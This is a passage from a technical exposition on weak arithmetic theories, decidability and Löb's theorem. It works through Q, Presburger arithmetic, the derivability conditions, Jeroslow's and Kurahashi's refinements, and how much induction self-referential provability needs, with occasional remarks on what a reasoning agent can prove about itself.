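All seven axioms hold. For instance, axiom 6 requires a × S0 = (a × 0) + a, and both sides are b. Since 0 + a = b and a + 0 = a, the law 0 + x = x and the commutativity of addition both fail. Associativity of addition fails too, since (0 + 0) + a = b and 0 + (0 + a) = 0 + b = a. Multiplication isn't commutative either, because a × 0 = 0 and 0 × a = a. Everything that Q proves is true in all of its models, so Q proves none of these laws. A program can compute the two tables, whereas Tennenbaum's theorem rules this out for nonstandard models of PA.

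None of this affects self-reference, because the diagonal lemma relies on only one particular substitution. So a theory can contain sentences about themselves while proving almost no general facts. An agent that reasons in Q can refer to its own code and verify any run of a program that halts, but it can't prove that a program which adds its input to zero always returns that input. (Löb's theorem also requires general facts about proofs, and there the lack of induction does matter.)

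### Addition without multiplication

Presburger arithmetic consists of axioms 1 to 4 and induction for every formula without ×. It proves the laws of addition that Q cannot. But it is complete, and a program can decide which sentences it proves, so it lacks self-reference even though it has induction.

The decision method removes quantifiers one at a time, starting from the inside. Take the claim that coins worth 3 and 5 can pay any amount above 7:

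∀x (7 < x → ∃z∃y (x = 3y + 5z)),

where 3y is short for y + y + y, and 5z similarly.

1. Remove ∃y. A suitable y exists exactly when 5z ≤ x and 3 divides x − 5z.
2. Remove ∃z. If some z of 3 or more works, then so does z − 3, because x − 5z grows by 15, which is a multiple of 3. So we need to try only 0, 1 and 2. The formula becomes "3 divides x, or 5 ≤ x and 3 divides x − 5, or 10 ≤ x and 3 divides x − 10".
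3. Remove ∀x. From 10 onwards every size comparison is true, and the rest depends only on the remainder when x is divided by 3. So 10, 11 and 12 stand for all larger numbers, and we also check 8 and 9. All five pass, and the sentence is true.

If the sentence had 6 in place of 7, it would be false, because we would also have to check x = 7, which fails. Presburger showed that every sentence about addition reduces in this way to a calculation with particular numbers. The axioms prove each step of the reduction, so they prove or refute every such sentence.

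The last step also shows that a formula about addition with one free variable always defines a set that eventually repeats at a fixed interval. The gaps between squares keep growing, so no such formula defines the set of squares, and therefore no formula in the language defines multiplication. The language also cannot encode sequences, because if it could, it could define x × y as the last entry of a sequence that starts at 0 and adds x at each of y steps. Gödel's β function encodes sequences using division by 1 + (i + 1)d, where d varies, but Presburger's language can express division only by fixed numbers such as 3.

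### Multiplication without addition

The logician Thoralf Skolem showed in 1930 that the theory of multiplication alone is also decidable. Multiplying two numbers adds the exponents of their primes. For example, 12 is 2² × 3 and 18 is 2 × 3², so their product is 2³ × 3³. A sentence about products therefore turns into claims about sums of exponents, one prime at a time, which Presburger's method can decide.

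A formula that uses only × cannot specify which prime comes first, so it cannot read the exponents in a number's prime factorisation as an ordered sequence. Julia Robinson, in *Definability and Decision Problems in Arithmetic*, observes that permuting the primes leaves every multiplication correct. If we swap 2 and 3 in all factorisations, 2 × 6 = 12 becomes 3 × 6 = 18. So any formula in × that is true of 2 is also true of 3. The same swap turns 2 + 2 = 4 into the false equation 3 + 3 = 9, so multiplication alone cannot define addition.

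Successor is enough to fix this. For nonzero z, she showed that x + y = z exactly when

S(xz) · S(yz) = S(zz · S(xy)).

To check this, write S as "1 +". The equation becomes

(1 + xz)(1 + yz) = 1 + z²(1 + xy).

Multiplying out gives 1 + xz + yz + xyz² = 1 + z² + xyz². Cancelling the common terms leaves (x + y)z = z², and if z is not 0, dividing by z gives x + y = z. For example, when x = 2, y = 3 and z = 5, both sides of the original equation are 176. When z is 0, both sides are 1 whatever x and y are, so that case needs a separate clause requiring x and y to be 0.

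The symbol + can therefore be dropped. Successor and multiplication can express everything in arithmetic, and Julia Robinson showed that successor and the relation "x divides y" can too. The facts about addition are still needed. After using her formula to translate Peano's axioms for + into S and ×, she had to add an axiom that each x and y have only one sum.

### Real numbers

A theory with both addition and multiplication can still be decidable if its variables range over something other than whole numbers. Tarski found a decision method for the real numbers with addition, multiplication and order, which works by removing quantifiers. For example, the claim that some real x satisfies x² + bx + c = 0 reduces to 4c ≤ b².

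Formulas in this language with one free variable define only finite unions of points and intervals, so none of them defines the set of natural numbers. The theory therefore has no way to number the entries of a sequence or the steps of a computation. The β function fails because division of real numbers never leaves a remainder, and no formula can require the quotient to be whole. Julia Robinson, however, found a formula in + and × that defines the integers among the rational numbers, so no program can decide which sentences about the rationals are true.

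### The theory R

Tarski, Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson introduced a theory much weaker than Q. Its name, R, is again just the next letter. Cheng (2019), in *Finding the limit of incompleteness I*, lists its axioms, which hold for all numerals m and n:

- every true sum m + n = k, such as 2 + 3 = 5
- every true product m × n = k
- m ≠ n, whenever m and n are different
- ∀x (x ≤ n → x = 0 ∨ x = 1 ∨ … ∨ x = n)
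- ∀x (x ≤ n ∨ n ≤ x)

Q proves the result of a search from these facts, so R can prove it too and therefore represents every computable function.

R has infinitely many axioms, and no finite list can replace them. Any finite part of R mentions only finitely many numerals, so it holds in a finite structure, such as the numbers up to a large enough limit, with every larger result replaced by that limit. The whole of R has no finite model, because it proves that all the numerals are different. For the same reason, R does not prove both axiom 1 and axiom 2 of Q, which together have no finite model.

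Some of R's axioms can also be dropped. If we strengthen the fourth group to "x ≤ n if and only if x is one of 0, 1, …, n", then according to Cheng we can drop the sums and the last group, as Julia Robinson's definition of addition might suggest. Each of the three remaining groups is necessary. Without the products, for instance, × could be interpreted as addition, and Presburger's method would decide every sentence.

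### Essential undecidability

A theory is essentially undecidable if no program can decide which sentences are theorems of it, or of any consistent extension in the same language. *How Much Propositional Logic Suffices for Rosser's Essential Undecidability Theorem?* (2020) credits Rosser (1936) with proving that PA is essentially undecidable and Tarski (1949) with naming the property. Every consistent theory that represents all computable functions, including Q and R, is essentially undecidable.

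Tarski, Mostowski and Robinson proved in *Undecidable Theories* (1953) that Q is no longer essentially undecidable if we remove any one of its seven axioms. Heck (2014), in *A question concerning incompleteness*, describes their example for axiom 7, the non-negative real numbers, where ½ is not a successor. Simple structures also serve as examples for the other six axioms.

| Axiom removed | A structure in which the other six hold |
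|---|---|
| 1 (Sx ≠ 0) | The single object 0, with S0 = 0 |
| 2 (Sx = Sy → x = y) | 0 and 1, with S1 = 1 and 1 + 1 = 1 |
| 3 (x + 0 = x) | The numbers, where x + y means y, and x × y means x if y > 0 and 0 if y = 0 |
| 4 (x + Sy = S(x + y)) | The numbers, where x + y means x and x × y means 0 |
| 5 (x × 0 = 0) | The numbers and an extra element ∞, with S∞ = ∞; every sum that involves ∞, and every product, is ∞ |
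| 6 (x × Sy = (x × y) + x) | The numbers, where x × y means 0 |
| 7 (x ≠ 0 → ∃y (x = Sy)) | The non-negative real numbers |

For each structure, a program can decide which sentences are true. The first two structures need only a finite check, Presburger's method handles the next four, and Tarski's handles the last. The true sentences of each structure form a complete, decidable theory that contains the remaining six axioms. If those six represented every computable function, so would the larger theory, and then it could not be decidable. So after any one axiom is removed, the other six cannot represent every computable function, and the proof of the diagonal lemma no longer works.

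The six axioms alone still form an undecidable theory. They prove "removed axiom → φ" exactly when Q proves φ, so a program that decided their theorems would also decide Q's. The same argument shows that every theory in this language that is consistent with Q is undecidable, and *On the relationships between some meta-mathematical properties of arithmetical theories* (2023) states this general result.

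Essential undecidability matters for an agent because it is equivalent to essential incompleteness, which means that no consistent extension with axioms that a program can recognise is complete. Cheng derives the equivalence from two facts. If a consistent theory with such axioms is complete, a program can decide whether it proves φ by listing proofs until it finds one of φ or of ¬φ. Conversely, if a consistent theory is decidable, a program can extend it to a complete, decidable theory by going through all sentences in order and adding each one that is consistent with the theory and the sentences added so far.

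Suppose an agent starts from Q and adds an axiom whenever it meets a question it can't settle. It may add infinitely many at once, such as PA's induction schema, and it may add false ones. As long as the resulting theory is consistent and a program can recognise its axioms, some sentences remain undecided. One of them is about a version of the two-button program X that searches the proofs of the enlarged theory.

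Changing the language doesn't help either. One theory interprets another if we can translate the second theory's symbols into formulas of the first so that the first proves all the translated axioms. As Simpson (2008), in *Notes on Undecidability and Incompleteness*, shows, a consistent theory with recognisable axioms that interprets Q is undecidable and incomplete. It takes very little to interpret Q. A theory of sets is enough if it has an empty set and allows any object to be added to any set. So is a version of Q by the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk in which some sums and products may not exist. (Dan Willard's theories that prove their own consistency also do without a guarantee that products exist.)

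The agent could get a complete theory by giving up multiplication and reasoning in Presburger arithmetic, where a program can answer every question stated in it. But the agent could no longer state general questions about what programs do, including questions about itself.

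## What must a theory prove about its own proofs for Löb's theorem to hold?

Robinson arithmetic (Q) can express that a sentence has a proof, and it can prove that any particular proof is valid, but it proves very little about proofs in general. Suppose φ → ψ and φ both have proofs. If we write out both proofs and add ψ as a last line, we get a proof of ψ by modus ponens. Q can prove this for any two particular proofs, but not for all proofs at once.

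Löb's theorem states that if PA proves the reflection claim □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. Its proof needs three general facts about □, known as the derivability conditions.

### The derivability conditions

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If PA proves φ, then PA proves □φ. | Whenever PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof. |
| D2 | PA proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). | PA proves that provability respects modus ponens. |
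| D3 | PA proves □φ → □□φ. | PA proves that if φ has a proof, then "φ has a proof" has a proof too. |

The labels vary between texts. In *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, for example, "D2" stands for □φ → □□φ.

D1 follows from Σ1-completeness, the fact that PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. Q is Σ1-complete too, so it satisfies D1 for its own provability predicate. D1 applies only to theorems, and it does not imply that PA proves φ → □φ for every φ. Gödel's sentence G is a counterexample. PA proves G → ¬□G, so if it also proved G → □G, it would prove the false sentence ¬G.

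For D2, PA has to prove that any two proofs can be joined. In Heck's encoding, the new proof is a number made up of the digits of the first proof, a 0, the digits of the second proof, another 0, and the digits of ψ. PA proves by induction that this number always exists and that every line in it is still correct. *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic*, a post on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list, notes that the derivability conditions do not hold for Q. PA satisfies all three, as do some much weaker theories with a little induction.

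D3 takes the most work to prove. It is a special case of provable Σ1-completeness, which means that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. Proving this requires formalising the argument for Σ1-completeness inside PA. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) presents the derivability conditions as a simpler route to the second incompleteness theorem that still requires formalising a key part of the first theorem inside the theory.

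Oberhoff avoids most of this work by changing the definition of a proof. He adds a rule that allows the line □A to follow the line A. The rule produces no new theorems, because by D1 □A is already a theorem whenever A is. D3 then becomes easy to prove, because adding the line □φ to a proof of φ gives a proof of □φ. The new rule refers to the provability predicate it helps define, so Oberhoff uses a program that runs on its own code to make the definition work.

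### Henkin's question

In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent, in PA, to its own provability (PA proves H ↔ □H). Gödel's sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability, and PA doesn't prove it. The answer for H is less obvious. If PA proves H, then H is true, and if PA does not prove H, then H is false, so neither case leads to an immediate contradiction.

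Georg Kreisel pointed out in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula expresses provability. Let □\*φ mean "φ has a proof, and φ is not the sentence 0 = 1". If PA is consistent, □\* is true of exactly the same sentences as □. But PA refutes □\*(0 = 1) by definition, and it also refutes 0 = 1, so it proves 0 = 1 ↔ □\*(0 = 1). This means 0 = 1 fits Henkin's description if we use □\*, even though PA refutes it.

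Martin Löb answered the question in 1955 by showing that PA proves H whenever the provability predicate satisfies D1, D2 and D3. His argument uses only the □H → H half of the equivalence, so it also shows that PA proves any sentence φ for which PA proves □φ → φ.

### The proof of Löb's theorem

Suppose that PA proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma provides a sentence L that means "if this sentence is provable, then φ". PA then proves each of these lines:

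| | Theorem of PA | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → φ)) | D1, applied to one half of line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | D2 and line 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → φ) → (□□L → □φ) | D2 |
| 5 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 3, 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 8 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 7 |
| 9 | L | Lines 1 and 8 |
| 10 | □L | D1, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | φ | Lines 8 and 10 |

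The proof resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns the sentence "if this sentence is true, then φ". If □ meant truth, line 7 (□φ → φ) would hold for every φ, and the argument would prove every sentence. The paradox does not arise in arithmetic because, by Tarski's theorem, arithmetic has no formula for truth. It does have a formula for provability, but with that formula the argument works only for those φ for which PA proves line 7.

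### Gödel's second incompleteness theorem

The sentence Con(PA) is ¬□(0 = 1). Since PA refutes 0 = 1, it proves that Con(PA) is equivalent to

□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent, is equivalent to reflection for the sentence 0 = 1. If PA proved Con(PA), then by Löb's theorem PA would prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA).

Saul Kripke observed that Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ. Then PA + ¬φ proves ¬□φ, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA + ¬φ. By Gödel's theorem, a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so PA + ¬φ is inconsistent. Therefore PA proves φ.

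Gödel only sketched a proof of the second incompleteness theorem in 1931, and the detailed paper he promised never appeared. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays published the first full proof in 1939, using conditions on the provability predicate that differ from Löb's. Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2018), in *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, note that Löb's conditions are essentially the same as properties Gödel had recorded earlier, when Gödel proposed treating provability as an operator in modal logic.

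### What this means for self-trust

Let γ be Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted. Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves γ, then γ is true (□γ → γ). If PA proved this implication, the eleven lines above would turn that proof into a proof of γ, even though the implication seems much weaker than γ itself. In general, PA proves reflection for φ (□φ → φ) exactly when it proves φ.

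PA can't even prove reflection for sentences that it refutes. It refutes 2 + 2 = 5, but it does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 has no proof. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ¬□ψ for any sentence ψ. If it did, it would also prove □ψ → ψ. It would then prove ψ by Löb's theorem and □ψ by D1, contradicting ¬□ψ. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot prove that an unlimited search will never find a proof that the left button pays 10.

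For Goldbach's conjecture, Con(PA) is enough to fill the gap. The negation ¬γ is Σ1, so PA proves ¬γ → □¬γ. If γ had a proof and were false, both γ and ¬γ would have proofs, and PA would be inconsistent. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves

Con(PA) → (□γ → γ).

PA+1, which is PA with Con(PA) added as an axiom, therefore proves □γ → γ. This does not contradict Löb's theorem, because □ means provability in PA. PA+1 proves the corresponding claim about its own proofs only if it proves γ.

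An agent that has found a proof of γ can still use it, since the proof itself derives γ. Reflection matters when an agent reasons about proofs it has not seen, such as those it might find later or those another agent relies on.

### Löb's theorem does not make PA unsound

Löb's theorem says that if PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ. The theorem requires PA to prove □φ → φ, and truth is not enough. PA is sound, so □φ → φ is true for every φ, but it does not follow that PA proves every φ and is therefore unsound. For example, if φ is 0 = 1, then □φ → φ is true because 0 = 1 has no proof in PA, but PA does not prove □φ → φ.

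Another mistake is to turn the theorem into the formula (□φ → φ) → φ, which is false when φ is 0 = 1. Normally, if we can derive B after adding A as an axiom, the original theory proves A → B. If we try this with □φ → φ as the added axiom, the derivation fails at line 10, because D1 requires that PA proves L, and we have proved L only by using the added axiom.

PA does prove a version with more boxes, the formalised Löb's theorem:

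□(□φ → φ) → □φ.

To prove it, call this whole formula ψ and reason in PA. Suppose □ψ and □(□φ → φ). D3 gives □□(□φ → φ), and D2 with □ψ then gives □□φ. D2 with □(□φ → φ) then gives □φ. So PA proves □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem it proves ψ.

### Are all three conditions necessary?

Löb's theorem can fail if we drop any one of D1, D2 and D3. Without D1, we can choose a formula that is false of every sentence, such as x ≠ x, which satisfies D2 and D3 trivially. Without D2, we can use □\*, which satisfies D1 and D3. In both cases, PA proves that the formula is false of 0 = 1, so PA proves reflection for 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1.

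The counterexamples for D3 are versions of Rosser's provability predicate, which counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number encodes a proof of ¬φ. Kogure and Kurahashi (2022) report in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* that some versions satisfy D2 and others satisfy D3. PA proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in Rosser's sense, so no version satisfies both.

A formula can satisfy all three conditions without expressing provability. Oberhoff gives the example of x = x, which is true of everything. With this formula as the provability predicate, reflection for φ is equivalent to φ, so Löb's theorem holds trivially.

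The proof also depends on the underlying logic, because line 6 uses □L twice, once through line 3 and once through line 5. Some logics do not allow a proof to use the same assumption more than once. Beklemishev and Shamkanov construct such a logic, which they call a toy example, where Löb's conditions hold but Gödel's argument fails.

### Jeroslow's proof without D2

Jeroslow (1973), in *Redundancies in the Hilbert-Bernays derivability conditions for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, proved a version of Gödel's theorem from fewer conditions. He wrote that one can do without the "first and second derivability conditions". It would be easy to take these for D1 and D2, but he was using Hilbert and Bernays's numbering. Their conditions are roughly as follows:

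1. If PA proves φ → ψ, then PA proves □φ → □ψ.
2. PA proves that if ∀x A(x) has a proof, then A(x) has a proof for each number x.
3. PA proves that if a basic computation gives a certain result, then the statement that it does so has a proof.

Jeroslow kept only a version of the third. In terms of Löb's conditions, he dropped D2, kept D1 and strengthened D3. Oberhoff and Kurahashi (2019, *A note on derivability conditions*) both describe the result this way.

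Jeroslow's proof uses a sentence that means "my negation is provable". Kurahashi's short proof of a close variant assumes that □ is a Σ1 formula satisfying D1 and that PA proves σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ.

1. Let J be a Σ1 sentence for which PA proves J ↔ □¬J.
2. Since J is Σ1, PA proves J → □J. It also proves J → □¬J, by step 1. So PA proves that if J holds, then J and ¬J both have proofs.
3. Suppose PA proved that no sentence has a proof if its negation has one. Then PA would prove ¬J.
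4. By D1, PA would then prove □¬J, and therefore J, so it would be inconsistent.

Instead of assuming σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence, Jeroslow himself used D3 for every term that describes a formula's number, not only for numerals. *The Derivability Conditions*, another post on the same mailing list, explains that his argument uses a stronger diagonal lemma, which produces a term t whose value is the number of a sentence containing t. If the language has enough function symbols, we can choose t to name the sentence ¬□(t) and let J be □(t). The strengthened D3 then gives J → □J directly. With the ordinary diagonal lemma, J is only equivalent to □¬J. By D3, if □¬J holds, then □¬J is provable, but we need a further condition to conclude that J is provable.

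Dropping D2 also changes the conclusion. Step 2 shows that J and ¬J would both have proofs, but without D2 we can't combine those proofs into a proof of 0 = 1. So Jeroslow's theorem shows that PA cannot prove "no sentence and its negation both have proofs", but it doesn't settle whether PA can prove "0 = 1 has no proof". PA can prove the second statement for □\*, which satisfies all the assumptions of Kurahashi's proof.

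Jeroslow wanted weaker conditions because some proof systems lack modus ponens (in the form logicians call the cut rule) and cannot prove that adding it would yield no new theorems. His theorem still applies to these systems.

### Which conditions rule out which consistency statement?

For the ordinary □, PA proves that three statements of its consistency are equivalent: that 0 = 1 has no proof, that no sentence and its negation both have proofs, and that some formula has no proof. For other predicates these can come apart, and Kurahashi worked out which conditions make each one unprovable. His results use three more conditions:

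- M: if PA proves φ → ψ, then PA proves □φ → □ψ. This is Hilbert and Bernays's first condition.
- E: if PA proves φ ↔ ψ, then PA proves □φ ↔ □ψ.
- C: PA proves (□φ ∧ □ψ) → □(φ ∧ ψ).

M implies E, and D2 is equivalent to M and C together. In every row of the table, □ is a Σ1 provability predicate, so D1 holds.

| Conditions | What PA then cannot prove | Source |
|---|---|---|
| D2 and D3 | 0 = 1 has no proof | Löb |
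| E, C and D3 | 0 = 1 has no proof | Kurahashi (2025) |
| M and D3 | No sentence and its negation both have proofs | Kurahashi (2019) |
| σ → □σ for every Σ1 sentence σ | No sentence and its negation both have proofs | Jeroslow; Kreisel and Takeuti |
| Hilbert and Bernays's second and third conditions | No sentence and its negation both have proofs | Kurahashi (2025) |
| D2 for all formulas in a single theorem, and a theorem that every law of logic is provable | Some formula has no proof | Montagna; Kurahashi (2019) |

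The second row comes from Kurahashi (2025), in *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem*. We can prove it using Gödel's sentence G, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□G:

1. By E, PA proves □G → □¬□G.
2. By D3, PA proves □G → □□G.
3. By C, PA proves □G → □(□G ∧ ¬□G).
4. PA proves that □G ∧ ¬□G is equivalent to 0 = 1, so by E it proves □G → □(0 = 1).

So PA proves ¬□(0 = 1) → ¬□G, and therefore ¬□(0 = 1) → G. Since PA does not prove G, it does not prove ¬□(0 = 1).

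This result needs all three of E, C and D3. For each condition, there is a predicate that satisfies the other two but for which PA proves that 0 = 1 is unprovable in that predicate's sense. The predicate □\* satisfies C and D3 but not E, since it treats 0 = 1 differently from the equivalent sentence 2 = 3. One version of Rosser's predicate satisfies M and D3, and therefore E, but not C. Another satisfies D2, and therefore E and C, but not D3. *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* (2019) shows that some Rosser predicates satisfy all of Hilbert and Bernays's conditions, so those conditions do not rule out a proof that 0 = 1 is unprovable either.

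E, C and D3 are enough for Gödel's second theorem, but Kurahashi derives only a weaker form of Löb's theorem from them. If we keep D2, however, we can weaken D3, for instance from □φ → □□φ to □□φ → □□□φ, and still prove Löb's theorem in full. The formalised version of Löb's theorem does not always hold when D3 is weakened in this way.

The last row of the table concerns the statement that Gödel used in 1931, that some formula has no proof. D1, D2 and D3 do not guarantee that this statement is unprovable, because D2 gives a separate theorem for each pair of formulas, and the last row requires a single theorem that covers all formulas. With that theorem, PA can prove that if 0 = 1 had a proof, every formula would have one. "Some formula has no proof" therefore implies "0 = 1 has no proof". PA cannot prove the second statement, so it cannot prove the first.

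### From consistency to soundness

In *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) study how the second theorem generalises from consistency to soundness. A Πk sentence is the negation of a Σk sentence, and a theory is Πk-sound if every Πk sentence it proves is true. For theories that include Q, Π1-soundness is the same as consistency. If such a theory proved a false Π1 sentence, it would be inconsistent, because it would also prove the sentence's negation, which is a true Σ1 sentence.

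Let T be a theory that includes IΣ1 and whose axioms are defined by a Σk formula. The generalised theorem is that if T is Πk-sound, then T does not prove its own Πk-soundness. When k is 1, this is Gödel's second theorem. When k is 2, it covers theories whose axioms no program can list, such as PA plus every true Π1 sentence. That theory proves Con(PA), and also Goldbach's conjecture if it is true, but it does not prove its own Π2-soundness.

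The proof reduces the general case to Gödel's theorem. Suppose T is Πk-sound and proves that it is. T's proof of its own soundness uses only finitely many axioms of T. Let T₀ consist of those axioms, a finite set of axioms for IΣ1, and, for each axiom in this list, the true sentence "this is an axiom of T". T₀ is consistent, because otherwise T would prove the negation of a true Σk sentence. Now reason in T₀. If T₀ were inconsistent, T would prove that one of the listed axioms is not an axiom of T. This is a Πk sentence, so it would be true, because T is Πk-sound. But T₀ proves that all of the listed axioms are axioms of T. So T₀ proves its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's second theorem.

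Suzuki and Yokoyama also give a converse, which they credit to Kikuchi and Kurahashi. Let T be an extension of PA whose axioms have a Σk definition. Then T is Πk-sound if and only if, for every Σk definition of its axioms, T does not prove the Πk-soundness of the theory so defined. Suppose T is not Πk-sound, so that it proves a false Πk sentence θ. Take any Σk definition of T's axioms and add "and θ is false". Since θ is false, the new formula defines the same axioms. But T proves θ, so it proves that nothing satisfies the new formula, and hence that the theory so defined has no axioms. PA proves that pure logic is Πk-sound, so T proves the Πk-soundness of that theory. Suzuki and Yokoyama themselves determine how much of PA's induction this equivalence needs.

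With a Σ2 definition of the axioms, a sound theory can prove its own Π1-soundness. Suzuki and Yokoyama give an example that they credit essentially to Niebergall. Let U be IΣ1 with every true Π1 sentence added, and let V be IΣ1 with the axiom "U is Π1-sound". U proves that V is Π1-sound, because that is a true Π1 sentence. V proves that U is Π1-sound, because that is one of its axioms. Let W consist of the sentences that both U and V prove. Since everything in W is a theorem of both, U and V each prove that W is Π1-sound, and so W proves it too. But by the generalised theorem, W does not prove that it is Π2-sound.

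## How much induction does reasoning about one's own proofs take?

D3 (□φ → □□φ) takes the most induction of the three derivability conditions, because the theory has to prove that whenever a number encodes a correct proof, there is a second proof that the first one is correct.

### Turning calculations into proofs

Suppose p encodes a proof of φ. To obtain D3, PA must prove that the sentence Proof(p, ⌜φ⌝), with the numeral for p in it, also has a proof. PA proves this for every Σ1 formula A, not just for Proof, but Bailitis (2024) explains in *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq* that the plain implication A → □A can fail when A has a free variable. For example, if PA proved x = 0 → □(x = 0), we could set x to 0 and conclude □(x = 0), because the x inside the box is only a symbol in a formula and isn't replaced. But a proof of the formula x = 0 would prove that every number is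 0.

PA instead proves A(x) → □A(ẋ), where the dot means that the numeral for the value of x replaces the variable. Addition is a simple case:

x + y = z → □(ẋ + ẏ = ż).

The proof is by induction on y.

1. If y is 0, then z is x. Axiom 3 gives a proof of ẋ + 0 = ẋ.
2. Suppose we have a proof of ẋ + ẏ = ż. Axiom 4 gives ẋ + Sẏ = S(ẋ + ẏ), and the right-hand side equals Sż. Adding these lines gives a proof of ẋ + Sẏ = Sż.

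The proofs this method builds are ordinary calculations from axioms 3 and 4, and each can be carried out in Q. PA needs induction only to show that such a calculation exists for every x and y.

Multiplication works the same way. Every Σ1 formula is equivalent to one built from Sx = y, x + y = z and x × y = z using ∧, ∨, ∃ and bounded ∀, so PA can extend the result to all Σ1 formulas by handling each connective and quantifier in turn. For ∀y < x A(y), for instance, a further induction combines the proofs of A(0), A(1), …, A(x − 1) into one. *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* describes the full proof as relatively straightforward but laborious. *Finite Kripke models and provability interpretations in quantified modal logic* (2026) cites a shortcut from lecture notes by Wilfried Buchholz, which derives the result for all Σ1 formulas from versions of D1 and D2 that allow dotted variables.

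The induction on y proves the claim "there is a proof of ẋ + ẏ = ż", which is Σ1. So IΣ1, which has induction for Σ1 formulas, can carry out the argument just as PA does. EA has induction only for bounded formulas, so it first needs a bound on the size of the proof.

### How large the proofs get

In Heck's encoding, the numeral for x is x copies of S followed by 0, so its Gödel number is larger than 16ˣ. The calculation of x + y takes about y steps, each with about x + y symbols, so its Gödel number is larger still. EA proves that numbers of this size exist, so we can restate the claim in EA as "some number below a bound of this size encodes a proof of ẋ + ẏ = ż" and apply bounded induction.

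Without the exponentiation axiom, EA becomes IΔ0, which is Q with induction for bounded formulas. IΔ0 can't prove that every number has a numeral of this kind. It can prove that every number has a shorter numeral, built by doubling and adding 1. For example, the shorter numeral for 13 is 2 × (2 × (2 × 1 + 1)) + 1. The length of the shorter numeral for x is proportional to the number of binary digits in x, so its Gödel number is at most a polynomial in x.

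The proofs themselves still grow too fast for IΔ0. Rohit Parikh proved in 1971 that if IΔ0 proves "for every x there is a y with property P", where P is bounded, then some fixed polynomial in x bounds the smallest such y. The usual argument for D3 turns a proof coded by a k-digit number p into one whose length is a polynomial in k, such as k² digits. A number with k² digits is roughly pᵏ, which is p¹⁰⁰ when p has 100 digits. The exponent grows with k, so no fixed polynomial in p bounds the new proof.

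An axiom much weaker than exponentiation provides large enough numbers. Under this axiom, if x has k binary digits and y has m, then 2 to the power k × m exists. Using it repeatedly gives numbers with k², k³ or k⁴ digits, but never 2ᵏ digits. In 1986, Sam Buss introduced S¹₂, a theory with this axiom and a restricted form of induction. It corresponds to polynomial-time computation. S¹₂ and similar theories are known as bounded arithmetic.

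S¹₂ cannot copy the argument for bounded quantifiers, because a proof that checks every y below x has x cases, and x is exponentially larger than its number of digits. It is still open whether S¹₂ proves A(x) → □A(ẋ) for every Σ1 formula A, according to Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026). But D3 needs this implication only for the provability formula. Checking a proof means going through its lines, and a proof has fewer lines than digits. It is therefore enough for D3 that S¹₂ proves the implication for a smaller class of formulas, Σᵇ₁, in which "for every" can range over the digits of a number but not over all the numbers below it.

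### Does Q satisfy any of the conditions?

Q satisfies D1, but David Auerbach wrote in a 2010 post, *Derivability conditions for Robinson arithmetic*, that it does not satisfy all three conditions. He blamed D3, because proving it means following the inductive definition of a proof, and Q has no induction. Later in the same discussion, Ali Enayat passed on a more cautious answer from Albert Visser, who doubted that anyone had published a proof that one of the conditions fails. Visser also pointed out that the question is ambiguous, since small changes in the coding lead to provability formulas that Q cannot prove equivalent. He guessed that only D1 holds, whichever sensible coding is used.

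Gödel's second incompleteness theorem still holds for Q. Visser (2026), in *On a Theorem by Bezboruah and Shepherdson*, compares two proofs that do not rely on Q satisfying D2 and D3.

Amala Bezboruah and John Shepherdson published the earlier result in 1976. It concerns PA⁻, a theory that has the usual laws of addition, multiplication and order but no induction, and that proves everything Q proves. Visser's version shows that PA⁻ cannot prove the consistency of even a toy theory with only two sentences, 0 = 1 and 0 = 1 → 0 = 1. The toy theory's only axiom is the second sentence, and its only rule is modus ponens.

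No actual proof in the toy theory ends with 0 = 1, because each line that reads 0 = 1 needs an earlier one. But PA⁻ has a model with a nonstandard "proof" that starts with endless repetitions of the axiom and finishes with a run of 0 = 1 that has a last line but no first line. Every line is correct, because each 0 = 1 follows from an earlier 0 = 1 and the axiom. A little induction rules out such a sequence by proving that there must be a first 0 = 1, so this method cannot work for EA.

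Georg Kreisel argued that if a theory cannot prove simple facts about proofs, its formula for consistency doesn't express consistency. Bezboruah and Shepherdson accepted this and called the question "devoid of any philosophical interest". Visser replies that Con(Q) has a definite meaning for the standard numbers, and that we can ask which axioms prove it without changing that meaning. Similarly, when mathematicians ask whether a theorem of set theory needs the axiom of choice, nobody objects that the theorem would mean something else without it. Visser's reply is convincing, at least if the question is what an agent with weak axioms can derive.

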